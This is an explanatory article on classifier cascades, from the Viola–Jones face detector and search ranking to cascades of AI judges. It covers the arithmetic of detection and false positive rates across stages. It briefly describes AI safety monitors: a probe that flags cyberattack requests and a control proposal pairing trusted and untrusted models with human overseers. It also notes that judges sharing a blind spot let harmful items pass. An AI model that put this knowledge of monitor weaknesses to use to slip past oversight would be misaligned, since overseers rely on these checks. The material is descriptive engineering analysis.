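# Classifier Cascades in Face Detection and Web Search as Precedents for Cascades of AI Judges

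## What is a cascade, and why look to face detectors and search engines?

A cascade is a sequence of tests that require increasing amounts of computation, each applied only to the items that the earlier tests left undecided. Engineers build one when they have many items, a good test that takes too much computation to run on all of them, and reason to think that most of the items don't need that test. Computer vision researchers used the design around 2000 to find faces in photographs. Web search engines use it to select a page of results from an enormous index. More recently, developers of language models have used it to check the models' inputs and outputs.

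Cascades appeal in face detection because a detector must make many decisions quickly. It examines small square windows at every position and size in an image and decides whether each one holds a face. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* (2001), report about 50,000 windows in a typical image, with at most a few dozen faces among them. At 15 frames per second, video requires 750,000 decisions every second.

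A search engine indexes billions of pages and shows perhaps ten. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*, wrote that an engine might have to score hundreds of thousands of documents within a few milliseconds. A single machine scoring them one at a time would have roughly ten nanoseconds for each document.

The newest case is judging a large batch of model outputs. An AI judge is a model, usually a language model working from a written rubric, that evaluates another model's output. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured a cost of about $12 per thousand judgments with GPT-6, a strong judge. That is $12,000 per million, and the developer pays again for every new checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training). JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, costs about four cents per thousand.

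The analogy between the three cases is imperfect. Faces and relevant pages are rare, so face detectors and search engines mostly reject candidates. Good answers from a language model are not rare, so a cascade of AI judges relies instead on difficult answers being rare, meaning those a small, fast judge can't settle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, assumes that most real workloads consist mainly of routine cases. That is plausible for many workloads but may well be false for a batch of maths solutions, because Li and colleagues found that JEV falls behind exactly where the verdict has to be derived, as in maths, code and logic.

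### A thousand items, ten positives

Suppose a thousand items arrive and ten are what someone is looking for. Those ten are the positives, and the base rate, the share of all incoming items that are truly positive, is 1 percent. A thorough test costs $1 per item and a crude one costs a cent. Running the thorough test on everything costs $1,000.

A cascade puts the crude test first. Each test in a cascade is a stage with its own model, computing needs and threshold, which is the score at which the stage changes its decision about an item. The crude test scores all thousand items and drops those below its threshold. With a strict threshold, it keeps 9 of the 10 positives and 198 of the 990 negatives. Its detection rate, the share of positives it keeps, is 90 percent, and its false positive rate, the share of negatives it keeps, is 20 percent. With a looser threshold, it keeps all ten positives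 but also half the negatives.

| First stage | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Items for the thorough test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Strict threshold | 9 | 198 | 207 | $217 |
| Loose threshold | 10 | 495 | 505 | $515 |

Catching the tenth positive costs an extra $298. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm a miss would do. Missing a face in a holiday photograph does little harm, but missing a request for help with a cyberattack may be serious.

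Accuracy is nearly useless for judging the crude test. At the loose threshold, the test is wrong about 495 items in a thousand, yet it halves the work and loses no positives. A test that rejected everything would be right 99 percent of the time and find no positives at all. Viola and Jones argued that it may be impossible to make a simple classifier with a low overall error but still possible to make one that almost never misses a positive, and they built their detector on this idea. Their simple classifier for faces wrongly passed about half of the non-faces, and they suggested that "pre-filter" might be a more accurate name for it.

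The saving also depends on the base rate. If 500 of the thousand items were positive, the loose threshold would send on all 500 plus 250 negatives, and the cascade would cost $760. The more items the first stage sends on, the less it must cost for the cascade to save money. Let the first stage cost *c*₁ per item and the second *c*₂, and let *p* be the share of items that the first stage sends on. The cascade costs *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂ per item, which is less than the cost of running the second test on everything only if *c*₁ is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*₂.

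Search engineers call the detection rate recall, meaning the share of relevant documents that survive a filtering stage. The documents that the first stage passes on are the candidate set. Search stages usually use a cutoff, a fixed number of top-scoring documents to pass on, whereas a face detector uses a threshold. A cutoff fixes the next stage's computation in advance, but the score a document needs to pass varies from query to query. With a threshold, that score stays the same and the amount of computation varies.

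### Exits on one side or both

The crude test in the example can reject an item but never accept one. In a cascade with this one-sided exit, early stages can only reject, so even an obvious face must pass every stage before it is accepted. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), the full journal account of their detector, points out that a positive window triggers every classifier in the cascade, which was acceptable because positive windows are so rare. One stage's mistake is enough to reject an item that should be accepted, while accepting an item that should be rejected takes a mistake at every stage.

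With a two-sided exit, an early stage may settle an item with either verdict. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) uses one of the simplest rules for image classification. The small model gives a probability to each possible label. If the highest probability is at least a threshold τ (0.7 in the paper), the cascade keeps the small model's answer. Otherwise, the large model classifies the image.

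A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question can use two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model already handling the request, so it needs very little extra computation. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and as harmful if its score is at or above the upper one. It sends only the requests in between to a second language model for closer examination.

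Escalation means passing an unsettled item to the next, more expensive judge, and the stronger judge that then decides is the fallback judge. Li and colleagues summarize the policy in their subtitle, "Accept When Confident, Escalate When Unsure". A judge cascade is a sequence of AI judges arranged this way, often with human reviewers at the end.

Suppose someone needs 1,000 answers marked right or wrong, at the same prices as before. The cheap judge is confident about 700 and escalates the other 300, so the bill is $310. The bill doesn't depend on the base rate of wrong answers. It is the same whether 10 are wrong or 500, provided the cheap judge is confident equally often.

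This freedom makes the cascade depend on whether the cheap first judge is right when it is confident. Calibration is the agreement between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* rests the whole scheme on it. A badly calibrated first judge can escalate too many easy cases, which visibly raises the bill. It can also keep hard cases that it gets wrong, and those errors go unnoticed unless somebody goes back and checks.

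### From two neural networks to language models

It is hard to say who had the idea first, but *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) is a clear early case in face detection. Its detector ran two neural networks over every 20-by-20-pixel window, moving one pixel at a time and repeating the scan at a series of image sizes. A 320-by-240-pixel image required 246,766 windows and took about 383 seconds on a workstation of the day.

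To speed it up, they trained another network on larger windows, 30 pixels across, to respond even when the face was up to five pixels off centre. This tolerance let it move in steps of ten pixels, so it checked far fewer windows, but it also raised many more false alarms. The two original networks then searched only the neighbourhoods it had flagged, and the system reported a face only where both detected one. Processing time fell to about 7.2 seconds.

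The fast version found fewer faces than the setup Rowley and colleagues preferred, which found 86.2 percent of those in their main test set. They describe the fast version's accuracy as comparable to that of their most conservative setup, which found 77.9 percent. They called the speed work preliminary and credited the technique of tolerating off-centre objects to an earlier licence-plate detector.

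In their 2004 paper, Viola and Jones describe the earlier pairing of a fast screening network with slow ones as a "two stage cascade" and present their own system as an extension of it to 38 stages. The average window went through fewer than two of those stages. They also mention related methods, including Fleuret and Geman's "chain" of tests for faces. Viola and Jones made the approach fast enough for ordinary use. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), theirs was the algorithm that ran live on digital cameras in the 2000s.

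Cascades came to search about a decade later. Good rankings tend to need elaborate scoring functions, which slow a search engine down. Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011), in *A Cascade Ranking Model For Efficient Ranked Retrieval*, addressed this conflict with a series of increasingly complex ranking functions that prune and reorder a shrinking set of documents. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Efficiently Rank*, lists the usual alternatives as more or faster hardware, caching, and low-level optimisation. In 2012, Chen and colleagues wrote that Viola and Jones had "arguably inspired most related subsequent research" on learned cascades, and described the 2011 ranking model as an adaptation of the same approach. The comparison makes sense because almost every page on the web is irrelevant to any given query, just as almost every window is not a face.

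Recent work on language models cites the 2001 Viola–Jones face detector. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call it "foundational" and say that recent work has adapted its paradigm to monitoring language models. They include a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to combine weak trusted models, strong untrusted ones and human overseers. Mitra and colleagues give the detector as a classical example of a prediction cascade. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), a paper on making yes-or-no decisions with language models, lists the detector in its references, along with Abraham Wald's 1945 article on sequential tests, in which a statistician stops drawing observations once the evidence is strong enough.

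These citations link judge cascades to earlier cascades, but most are only a sentence long and suggest a closer resemblance than there is. Kramár and colleagues summarise the lesson of the face detector as "reserving expensive compute only for ambiguous cases". That fairly describes their own two-threshold system, but not quite the detector, which runs every stage on even the most obvious face. Not everyone in the field traces the idea to the same source. Li and colleagues, who study judge cascades specifically, discuss FrugalGPT, a cascade for generating answers more cheaply, and a 2025 judge cascade by Jung and colleagues, but their review of related work omits face detection. A designer of judge cascades today could therefore easily know the two-model version of the idea but little of what vision and search engineers learned by running longer cascades.

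### Where cascades go wrong

Much of what they learned concerns early rejection, which can go badly. *WebOverlay* (2026), for example, describes a model that finds overlays, such as pop-ups, on web pages, and reports an attempt to reduce computation by placing a small detector in front as a gate. On 2,364 pages, a threshold that still forwarded 88.6 percent of the traffic lost 5 percent of the true overlays, and one that cut the traffic to 36.4 percent lost almost 40 percent. Improving the main model could not recover those overlays, because it never received the pages. The first face filter, by contrast, discarded half of the non-faces and almost no faces. Both filters are fast tests placed before a slower one, but the face filter ranks its items well. By the break-even rule above, the overlay gate at its 88.6 percent setting would also have to use less than about a ninth of the main model's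 computation to save any computation overall.

A cascade's designer must also decide how to divide computation among the stages, aiming to keep the average per item low. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a spam filter must average less than 10 milliseconds per message. It can spend 30 milliseconds on the occasional message that hides its text in an image if checking the sender's address is enough to deal with most of the others in under one millisecond. A fairly slow test can therefore belong near the front if it removes enough items to save more time than it takes, which is why their method sets the order of the tests by optimisation.

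Errors also accumulate, but differently in the two designs. With a one-sided exit, misses compound, so ten stages that each lose 1 percent of the positives reaching them together lose almost 10 percent of all positives. With a two-sided exit, the total is the sum of the mistakes each stage makes on the items it settles. If the first judge in the earlier example is wrong about 2 percent of its 700 confident verdicts, and the fallback judge about 10 percent of the 300 harder ones, the cascade makes 14 + 30 = 44 mistakes in a thousand. A better fallback judge can reduce only the 30, because the items behind the other 14 never reach it.

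## How did the Viola–Jones face detector reject most of an image so cheaply?

An early stage that can only reject must be very fast and almost never miss a face. Viola and Jones met both requirements with measurements that each take only a few memory look-ups, and with a learning algorithm that picks a handful of useful measurements from about 160,000. They trained each later stage on the image windows that earlier stages had wrongly let through.

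### Comparing rectangles

The detector classifies windows of 24 by 24 pixels using features, each of which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside the window. The simplest kind subtracts the sum of the pixels in one rectangle from the sum in an adjacent rectangle of the same size. A three-rectangle feature compares a central strip with the strips on either side, and a four-rectangle feature compares diagonal pairs of rectangles.

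Each different position, height and width of the rectangles gives a different feature. Wang (2014) counted 162,336 of them for one window in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, a reimplementation with published code. The window has only 576 pixels, so the features overlap heavily. Viola and Jones call them "somewhat primitive" compared with filters that can respond to an edge at any angle.

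What makes up for the crudeness is speed, which comes from a table called the integral image. The table has one entry for each pixel of the image, and the entry holds the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself. A program can fill the table in a single pass by keeping running totals. After that, it can find the sum of the pixels in any rectangle from the four entries at the rectangle's corners:

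sum = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

Suppose the entries are 500 at the bottom right, 300 at the top right, 280 at the bottom left and 180 at the top left. The rectangle's pixels then add up to 500 − 300 − 280 + 180 = 100. Both subtractions remove the region above and to the left of the rectangle, so the program adds that region's 180 back once.

Two adjacent rectangles share two corners, so a two-rectangle feature needs six look-ups instead of eight. A three-rectangle feature needs eight, and a four-rectangle feature nine. The number of look-ups doesn't depend on the size of the rectangles. In a window 240 pixels wide, a two-rectangle feature can cover 57,600 pixels and still need only six.

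This also changed how the detector searches for faces of different sizes. Most detectors of the time kept the window fixed and repeatedly shrank the image, producing a stack of smaller copies called a pyramid. Viola and Jones left the image alone and enlarged the rectangles instead. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, their whole detector took about 0.067 seconds to process a 384-by-288-pixel image. Building a 12-level pyramid for an image of that size would have taken most of that time, about 0.05 seconds, before any windows were classified.

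The detector also corrects for lighting, since a face in shadow has weaker contrasts than one in sunlight. It divides each window's feature values by the standard deviation of the window's pixels, so it doesn't have to rewrite the pixels themselves. It calculates the standard deviation from the mean of the pixels and the mean of their squares, using a second integral image, built from squared pixel values, to find the mean of the squares.

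### One feature per round

Computing all 160,000 features for every window would take far too long, even at six look-ups each. Viola and Jones guessed that a very small number would be enough, and used AdaBoost to find them. Freund and Schapire introduced this algorithm in 1995 to combine many weak classifiers, which only have to beat chance, into a strong one. In the face detector, each weak classifier is a single feature with a threshold and a direction, for example "face if the value is above 40".

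AdaBoost gives every training window a weight, with the total initially split equally between faces and non-faces. In each round, the algorithm tries every feature with every threshold that changes how some window is classified, and keeps the combination with the lowest weighted error, ε. It then multiplies the weights of the correctly classified windows by β = ε / (1 − ε) and rescales all the weights to sum to one.

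If a feature has a weighted error of 0.2, then β is 0.25, and the weights of the windows it got right shrink to a quarter. The windows it got wrong held a fifth of the total weight before the update and half afterwards. The next round will therefore favour a feature that does well on the windows this one got wrong.

The finished classifier takes a weighted vote of its features. Each feature has a weight of α = log(1/β), and the classifier accepts a window if the features that classify it as a face have at least half of the total weight. With natural logarithms, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.39, and an error of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.20. Viola and Jones found errors between 0.1 and 0.3 for the features chosen early, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for those chosen later, when the remaining problem was harder.

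With 20,000 training windows and 160,000 features, there are 3.2 billion distinct weak classifiers to consider in each round. For each feature, the program sorts the windows by feature value and finds the best threshold in one pass over the sorted list. It doesn't need to re-examine the features it chose earlier, because the weights already reflect how well they did on every window. Viola and Jones estimated that choosing 200 features this way takes about 10¹¹ operations. An older method that re-tests the whole classifier with each candidate feature would have needed about 10¹⁶.

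The first two features the algorithm chose for faces are easy to interpret. One compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, which are usually brighter. The other compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. People chose the rectangle patterns and labeled the faces, but they gave the algorithm no explicit information about eyes or noses.

Those two features are enough for the first stage of the cascade if its threshold is low enough. AdaBoost's usual threshold, half of the total vote, is meant to keep overall errors low. With only two features, the one with the larger vote then decides the result alone. If the threshold drops to the size of the smaller vote, a window passes when either feature responds, so more faces and more non-faces get through. Using a separate set of validation images, Viola and Jones could lower the threshold until the stage kept all of the faces and passed about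 half of the non-faces. The whole test takes about 60 processor instructions. They estimated that comparing a window with even a simple template of a face would take at least 20 times as many operations.

### Training each stage on the survivors

The later stages have more features, but the same algorithm chooses them. The designer sets a highest acceptable false positive rate and a lowest acceptable detection rate for each stage, and a target false positive rate for the whole cascade. Training then goes like this:

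1. Train a classifier with one feature on the faces and the current set of non-faces.
2. Lower its threshold until it keeps the required share of the validation faces that reach it.
3. Check how many non-faces it now passes. If there are too many, add a feature and go back to step 2.
4. Once the stage meets both targets, run the cascade built so far over images that contain no faces. Every window it accepts is a mistake.
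5. Discard the old non-faces, use these mistakes as the non-faces for the next stage, and start again.
6. Stop when the whole cascade's false positive rate is below its target.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. The loop first secures the detection rate, then adds features until the false positive rate comes down. A single stage doesn't have to be very selective, because false positive rates multiply across stages, just as detection rates do. Ten stages that each pass 30 percent of non-faces together pass only about 6 in a million.

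The detector in the journal article was designed somewhat less automatically than this. To save training time, Viola and Jones chose the sizes of the first seven stages partly by hand, and in later stages they added 25 features at a time. Training took weeks on one 466 MHz workstation, though they later cut it to about a day by using several machines. They had no method for optimizing the number of stages, their sizes and their thresholds together, which they called "a tremendously difficult problem". They also reported that the exact number and size of the stages were not critical to performance.

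Step 5 is probably the most important idea. The second stage trains on non-faces that happen to have a dark band above a light one. It doesn't train on blank walls, because the first stage can already reject those. The third stage trains on the non-faces that got past the first two. Samples in Wang's article show that by the stages numbered in the twenties, the non-faces in the training set look more and more like real faces.

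The procedure also uses far more non-faces than any one classifier could train on. Viola and Jones had 4,916 hand-labelled faces and 9,500 images without faces, which contained about 350 million windows. Each stage trained on at most 6,000 of those windows, but the later stages got theirs by searching the whole collection. Viola and Jones also considered training one large classifier and saving time by stopping the calculation early whenever the votes so far made a face seem very unlikely. The drawback they saw was that a single classifier would have to learn from perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 non-faces chosen in advance, most of them easy to reject.

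However, the better the cascade gets, the harder it is to find new mistakes to train on. If it wrongly accepts one window in 100,000, then 350 million windows yield only 3,500 examples, fewer than the 6,000 limit. Wang had the same problem. Wang aimed for stages that kept 99.5 percent of faces and passed at most half of the non-faces, and each new stage needed 2,000 new false positives, half for training and half for validation. If every stage just meets such a target, about one non-face in a million survives twenty stages, so finding 2,000 of them means scanning about two billion windows. Wang's 31 stages took around 24 hours to train on an eight-core machine, partly for this reason and partly because the later stages needed many more features.

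Wang also limited the size of each stage, never allowing more than about 200 features, so that a stage that could not reach its targets would not keep growing. Past the limit, the program lowered the threshold until the stage kept enough faces, accepted the resulting false positive rate, and left the difficult non-faces for the next stage.

A second drawback is that each stage depends on the ones before it. A stage's false positive rate is measured only on the windows that reach it, which are harder than average. To keep the same share of faces, a late stage must let through a larger share of its non-faces than it would if it received windows at random. Changing an early stage also changes the training set of every later stage. This makes two cascades awkward to compare, because their stages are soon trained on different data.

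### The average cost of a window

The finished detector in the journal article has 38 stages with 6,060 features in total. The first stage has two features and rejects about half of the non-faces. The second has ten and rejects about 80 percent of those that reach it. The next two stages have 25 features each, the three after that have 50 each, and the rest vary in size.

The average number of features per window depends on how many windows reach each stage. Let *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on be the number of features in each stage, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the share of incoming windows that each stage passes on. The expected number of features per window is

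*N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ × *p*₁ + *n*₃ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ + …

and so on through the last stage. Since faces are so rare, each *p* is practically the same as the stage's false positive rate. For the first three stages, the calculation looks like this:

| Stage | Features | Share of windows reaching it | Features per average window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
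| Total | 37 | | 9.5 |

The second stage accounts for more than half of this work, even though half of the windows never reach it.

At the table's rounded rejection rates, the stages it lists compute an average of 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 features per window. Viola and Jones measured the same average on their test images for the whole cascade, including the 35 stages the table leaves out. Those stages can only add to the average, so at least one of the early stages must have rejected more windows in the test than the rounded rates in the table. If the second stage did reject 80 percent, the first must have rejected more than 60 percent.

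One possible reason is that the test photographs contained more plain background than the images behind the rounded rates. The average work per window depends on the images as well as the detector, and a photograph of a clear sky takes less work than one of a crowd. Another possibility is that the figure of 8 comes from an earlier version of the detector. The technical report *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) gave over 80,000 operations in total and an average of 270 processor instructions per window for a cascade of 32 stages. The journal article repeats both numbers for 38 stages. The conference paper *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) reported an average of 10 features per window, closer to what the formula gives, for a 38-stage detector with 6,061 features.

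Whichever average is right, the detector skips almost all of its features on almost every window. At an average of 8 features per window, it computes about 0.13 percent of them. To accept a window that contains a face, it must compute all 6,060, roughly 760 times the average. If each of the 507 faces in the test images were detected in twenty overlapping windows, those windows would add about 0.8 features to the average.

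### Does the cascade lose accuracy?

To test whether the cascade's speed reduced its accuracy, Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. They trained the first stage on 5,000 faces and 10,000 random non-faces. Each later stage used the same faces and 5,000 false positives from the stage before it. They trained the single classifier on all of these examples together.

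The cascade was about as accurate as the single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times faster. It could not have been more than ten times faster, because every window has to go through at least the 20 features of the first stage. The speedup came close to that limit, so the first stage alone must have rejected nearly all the windows.

The comparison is fair to the single classifier, and maybe generous, because it was trained on all the difficult non-faces found while training the cascade. Viola and Jones noted that it would have been hard to choose a good set of non-faces without the cascade. The test therefore isolates the effect of splitting the features into stages. It doesn't measure the benefit of using a cascade to find training examples, which could well be larger.

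A 200-feature classifier that Viola and Jones tested was not good enough for practical use. It found 95 percent of faces but wrongly accepted one non-face in 14,084, and a practical detector's false-positive rate must be closer to one in a million. It also took 0.7 seconds to scan an image that the full cascade could scan in 0.067 seconds.

Viola and Jones tested the full detector on the MIT+CMU set, a standard collection of 130 images with 507 frontal faces. A fine scan of these images produces 75,081,800 windows, about 148,000 for every face. The detector usually finds the same face in several neighbouring windows, so the program merges overlapping detections into one before counting them. The table gives the share of faces found at several numbers of false detections over the whole set, along with the figures Viola and Jones collected for rival systems.

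| False detections | Viola–Jones | Viola–Jones, vote of three | Rowley–Baluja–Kanade | Schneiderman–Kanade | Roth–Yang–Ahuja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% | – | – |
| 31 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 86.0% | – | – |
| 65 | 92.0% | 93.1% | – | 94.4% | – |
| 78 | 92.1% | 93.1% | – | – | 94.8% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 89.2% | – | – |
| 167 | 93.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | – | – |

The Viola–Jones detector was competitive on accuracy but not the best. At ten false detections, Rowley and colleagues' neural networks did clearly better. Schneiderman and Kanade's detector found more faces at 65 false detections, and Roth, Yang and Ahuja's did at 78, though their test left out five images with line-drawn faces, which probably helped. But the Viola–Jones detector was about 15 times faster than Rowley and colleagues' and about 600 times faster than Schneiderman and Kanade's.

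The speed and accuracy figures come from different scans. According to the conference paper, its accuracy results, which are the same as the journal's, come from the fine scan. The timing of 0.067 seconds comes from a coarser scan that starts with larger faces and moves the window in bigger steps, which cuts the number of windows in the test set to 18.9 million. Viola and Jones reported only a slight loss of accuracy from the bigger steps. Similarly, the factor of 15 is a speed comparison with Rowley and colleagues' fastest system, while their column in the table combines results from several versions.

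Because the exit is one-sided, loosening later stages can't recover a face that an earlier stage rejected. To find more faces, Viola and Jones lowered the threshold of the last stage until it accepted everything, then removed that stage and began lowering the threshold of the one before it. The bottom of the table shows that this soon helps very little. Going from 167 to 422 false detections raised the detection rate from 93.9 to 94.1 percent, or about one more face for 255 more false detections. Earlier stages had presumably rejected most of the faces still missing.

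The vote of three in the table combines three cascades and keeps a detection only if at least two of them agree. At ten false detections, the vote did quite a bit better than the single detector, but at 167 it did slightly worse. Viola and Jones attributed this to correlated errors, which are mistakes the detectors share more often than they would by chance. The three cascades were trained in nearly the same way, with different starting sets of non-faces and slightly different weights for the two kinds of error, so they tended to fail on the same windows.

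### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

AdaBoost treats a missed face and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a weakness when building these stages. Suppose one feature misclassifies 10 percent of the faces and 10 percent of the non-faces, while another accepts every face but also 40 percent of the non-faces. If each class has half of the weight, the errors are 0.10 and 0.20, so AdaBoost chooses the first feature. The second is better for an early stage because it rejects 60 percent of the non-faces without missing a face. Lowering the stage's threshold afterwards only partly helps, because AdaBoost has already chosen the features.

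In their 2001 paper on asymmetric AdaBoost, Viola and Jones argued that giving faces more weight at the start of training hardly helps the detector avoid missing them. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, this method multiplies the weight of each face by √*k* and divides the weight of each non-face by √*k*. But AdaBoost rebalances the weights after every round, so only the first feature would reflect the change, and the remaining features would again treat both errors alike.

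Viola and Jones's solution, asymmetric AdaBoost, spreads the extra weight over all the rounds. For a stage with four features and *k* = 16, the naive method makes faces 16 times heavier relative to non-faces before the first round. Asymmetric AdaBoost instead doubles their relative weight before each of the four rounds. The total factor is still 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the higher penalty for missing a face now affects the choice of every feature.

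Viola and Jones first trained classifiers with four features on 1,500 faces and 5,000 non-faces. At a detection rate of 99 percent, the new method produced about 20 percent fewer false positives than the naive one. Removing more false positives in the early stages would also save time, because later stages would have fewer windows to process. They then trained two complete cascades and ran both on the MIT+CMU images. At a detection rate of 91 percent, the asymmetric cascade made half as many false detections as the other.

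The halving is harder to interpret than the 20 percent. The asymmetric cascade had 38 stages and the other had 34, because Viola and Jones kept adding stages to each until it made fewer than 100 mistakes on a validation set. Each cascade also collected its own non-faces during training, and they warned that comparing the results was "useful but potentially risky". The baseline is also not quite clear, since they call it naive asymmetric boosting in the text but normal boosting in the graph.

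This detector also differs from the journal article's, although both have 38 stages. Its first four stages have 1, 5, 20 and 50 features, chosen from more than six million candidates. We therefore can't treat the halved false detections as an improvement on the results in the journal's table.

Other researchers have since disputed the reasoning behind the method. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro (2015), in *Shedding Light on the Asymmetric Learning Capability of AdaBoost*, argued that unequal starting weights are enough on their own. If γ is the share of the starting weight on the positives, they showed, then AdaBoost reduces an upper bound on

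γ × (error on positives) + (1 − γ) × (error on negatives)

over the entire run, not only in the first round. The first feature and the size of its vote both reflect the unequal weights, and both determine how the weights change afterwards. In later rounds, the emphasis on positives depends on γ and on how well the earlier features have dealt with each class. If they have neglected the positives, the next round makes up for it.

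Their experiments support this. On a public spam dataset, raising γ from 1/2 to 7/8 reduced missed positives from 4.84 to 2.33 percent and raised false alarms from 6.18 to 11.75 percent. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part I* (2015) reexamined the four-round illustration that Viola and Jones had used against the naive method and found that the intended asymmetry builds up from round to round even there. Its companion, *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part II* (Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro, 2015), studied many cost-sensitive variants and found that plain unequal starting weights gave the best results.

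Part of the disagreement may come from the use of different versions of AdaBoost. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro worked mainly with the version in which each feature outputs only yes or no. Viola and Jones's 2001 paper used one in which a feature also outputs a degree of confidence. In that version, the update does make the total weights of faces and non-faces equal after each round, so Viola and Jones described the weights correctly for their own algorithm. It doesn't follow as easily that the higher penalty for missing a face is lost in later rounds, because the bound on the overall error still includes it.

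Starting with unequal weights is the simpler method, and it has a practical advantage in building a cascade because training can stop after any round. Asymmetric AdaBoost divides the extra weight across the rounds, so the number of rounds must be set in advance. But the training loop adds features until a stage meets its targets, and nobody can know beforehand how many that will take. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro made this point about cascades specifically, but they tested their argument on artificial data and on credit, diabetes and spam records. They did not retrain the face detector, so Viola and Jones's measurement of a 20 percent reduction on faces still stands, whatever explains it.

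## How do errors add up across stages, and when should evaluation stop?

Misses compound from stage to stage because each stage sees only the faces that the earlier ones kept. Suppose 1,000 faces enter a cascade. The first stage keeps 990, and the second keeps 980 of those 990. The two detection rates are 990/1,000 and 980/990, and multiplying them gives 980/1,000 because the 990s cancel. The same thing happens with any number of stages. Let *d*ᵢ be the share of the faces reaching stage *i* that it keeps, and *f*ᵢ the share of the non-faces reaching it that it wrongly passes. The detection rate *D* and false positive rate *F* of a cascade with *k* stages are then

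*D* = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₖ

*F* = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

These rules don't assume anything about how the mistakes of different stages are related, because each stage's rates are conditional on the earlier stages. Viola and Jones define each rate on the examples that reach that stage, and Sychel, Klęsk and Bera (2020), in *Relaxed Per-Stage Requirements for Training Cascades of Classifiers*, write the rates as conditional probabilities.

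Multiplying rates measured separately on all the items assumes that the stages make errors independently. If two stages each keep 90 percent of all faces, multiplying gives 81 percent, but the cascade keeps 90 percent if both stages miss the same faces and 80 percent if they never miss the same face. The possible error is proportionally much larger for false positives. If two stages each pass 10 percent of all non-faces, multiplying gives 1 percent, but the true figure is 10 percent if both pass the same ones. Shared mistakes therefore do no extra harm to the detection rate but can greatly increase the false positive rate. The same arithmetic applies to AI judges with a common blind spot.

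Saberian and Vasconcelos wrote in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning* (2014) that most methods for designing cascades rely on assumptions, such as independent stages, that don't hold in practice. Designers are tempted to assume independence because they can't measure a later stage's conditional rates until they have trained the earlier stages.

A similar confusion can affect estimates of computing time. Viola and Jones estimate the average number of features per window by multiplying the shares of windows that successive stages pass on. This formula is correct if each share is measured on the windows that actually reach that stage. Sychel and colleagues call it incorrect because they take each share to be an average of the stage's pass rates for faces and non-faces, weighted by the original base rate. Suppose 1 percent of windows are faces, and each of two stages keeps every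 face and passes 10 percent of non-faces. At the original base rate, each stage would pass 10.9 percent of windows, so 1.19 percent would reach the third stage. The true figure is 1.99 percent, because faces make up about 9 percent of the windows that reach the second stage, which therefore passes 18.3 percent of the windows it receives. For face detection the difference hardly matters, since faces are much rarer than 1 percent.

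### How accurate each stage must be

The table applies the product rules to a few designs.

| Stages | Faces kept by each | Non-faces passed by each | Faces kept overall | Non-faces passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 30% | 90% | 6 in a million |
| 20 | 99.5% | 50% | 90% | 1 in a million |
| 38 | 99% | 70% | 68% | 1.3 in a million |
| 38 | 99.8% | 70% | 93% | 1.3 in a million |

Each stage of a longer cascade can be less selective, but it also has to miss fewer faces. If each stage kept 99 percent of the faces that reached it, a cascade as long as Viola and Jones's would lose almost a third of all faces. Their detector found 92 percent of the test faces at 65 false detections, so each stage kept about 99.8 percent on average and missed roughly one face in 450. The design in the second row became a common default, though Saberian and Vasconcelos remark that "there is nothing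 special about these values".

Rates this high are hard to measure. With 1,000 validation faces, rates of 99.8 and 99.6 percent correspond to two misses and four, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Towards Optimal Training of Cascaded Detectors*, Brubaker, Mullin and Rehg (2006) therefore treat the performance of the whole cascade as a random quantity. If a stage keeps *m* of *M* validation faces, and every true rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the stage's true detection rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *m* + 1 and *M* − *m* + 1. To estimate the cascade's overall detection rate, their program draws a random rate for each stage from its distribution, multiplies the rates, and repeats this many times.

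Suppose each of twenty stages misses 5 of 1,000 validation faces. Simple multiplication predicts an overall detection rate of 90.5 percent. The beta model gives an average of about 88.7 percent, with most draws between 87 and 90.5 percent. Part of the drop comes from the model's starting assumption, which effectively adds one miss to every stage. But Brubaker and colleagues found the spread significant for a twenty-stage cascade even with 1,000 faces and 1,000 non-faces to validate each stage. A designer with fixed targets can allow for the spread by aiming higher than necessary. Brubaker and colleagues point out that the right margin changes with the number of stages, so a designer who doubles the length of the cascade must recalculate it.

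### What an early stage rejects stays rejected

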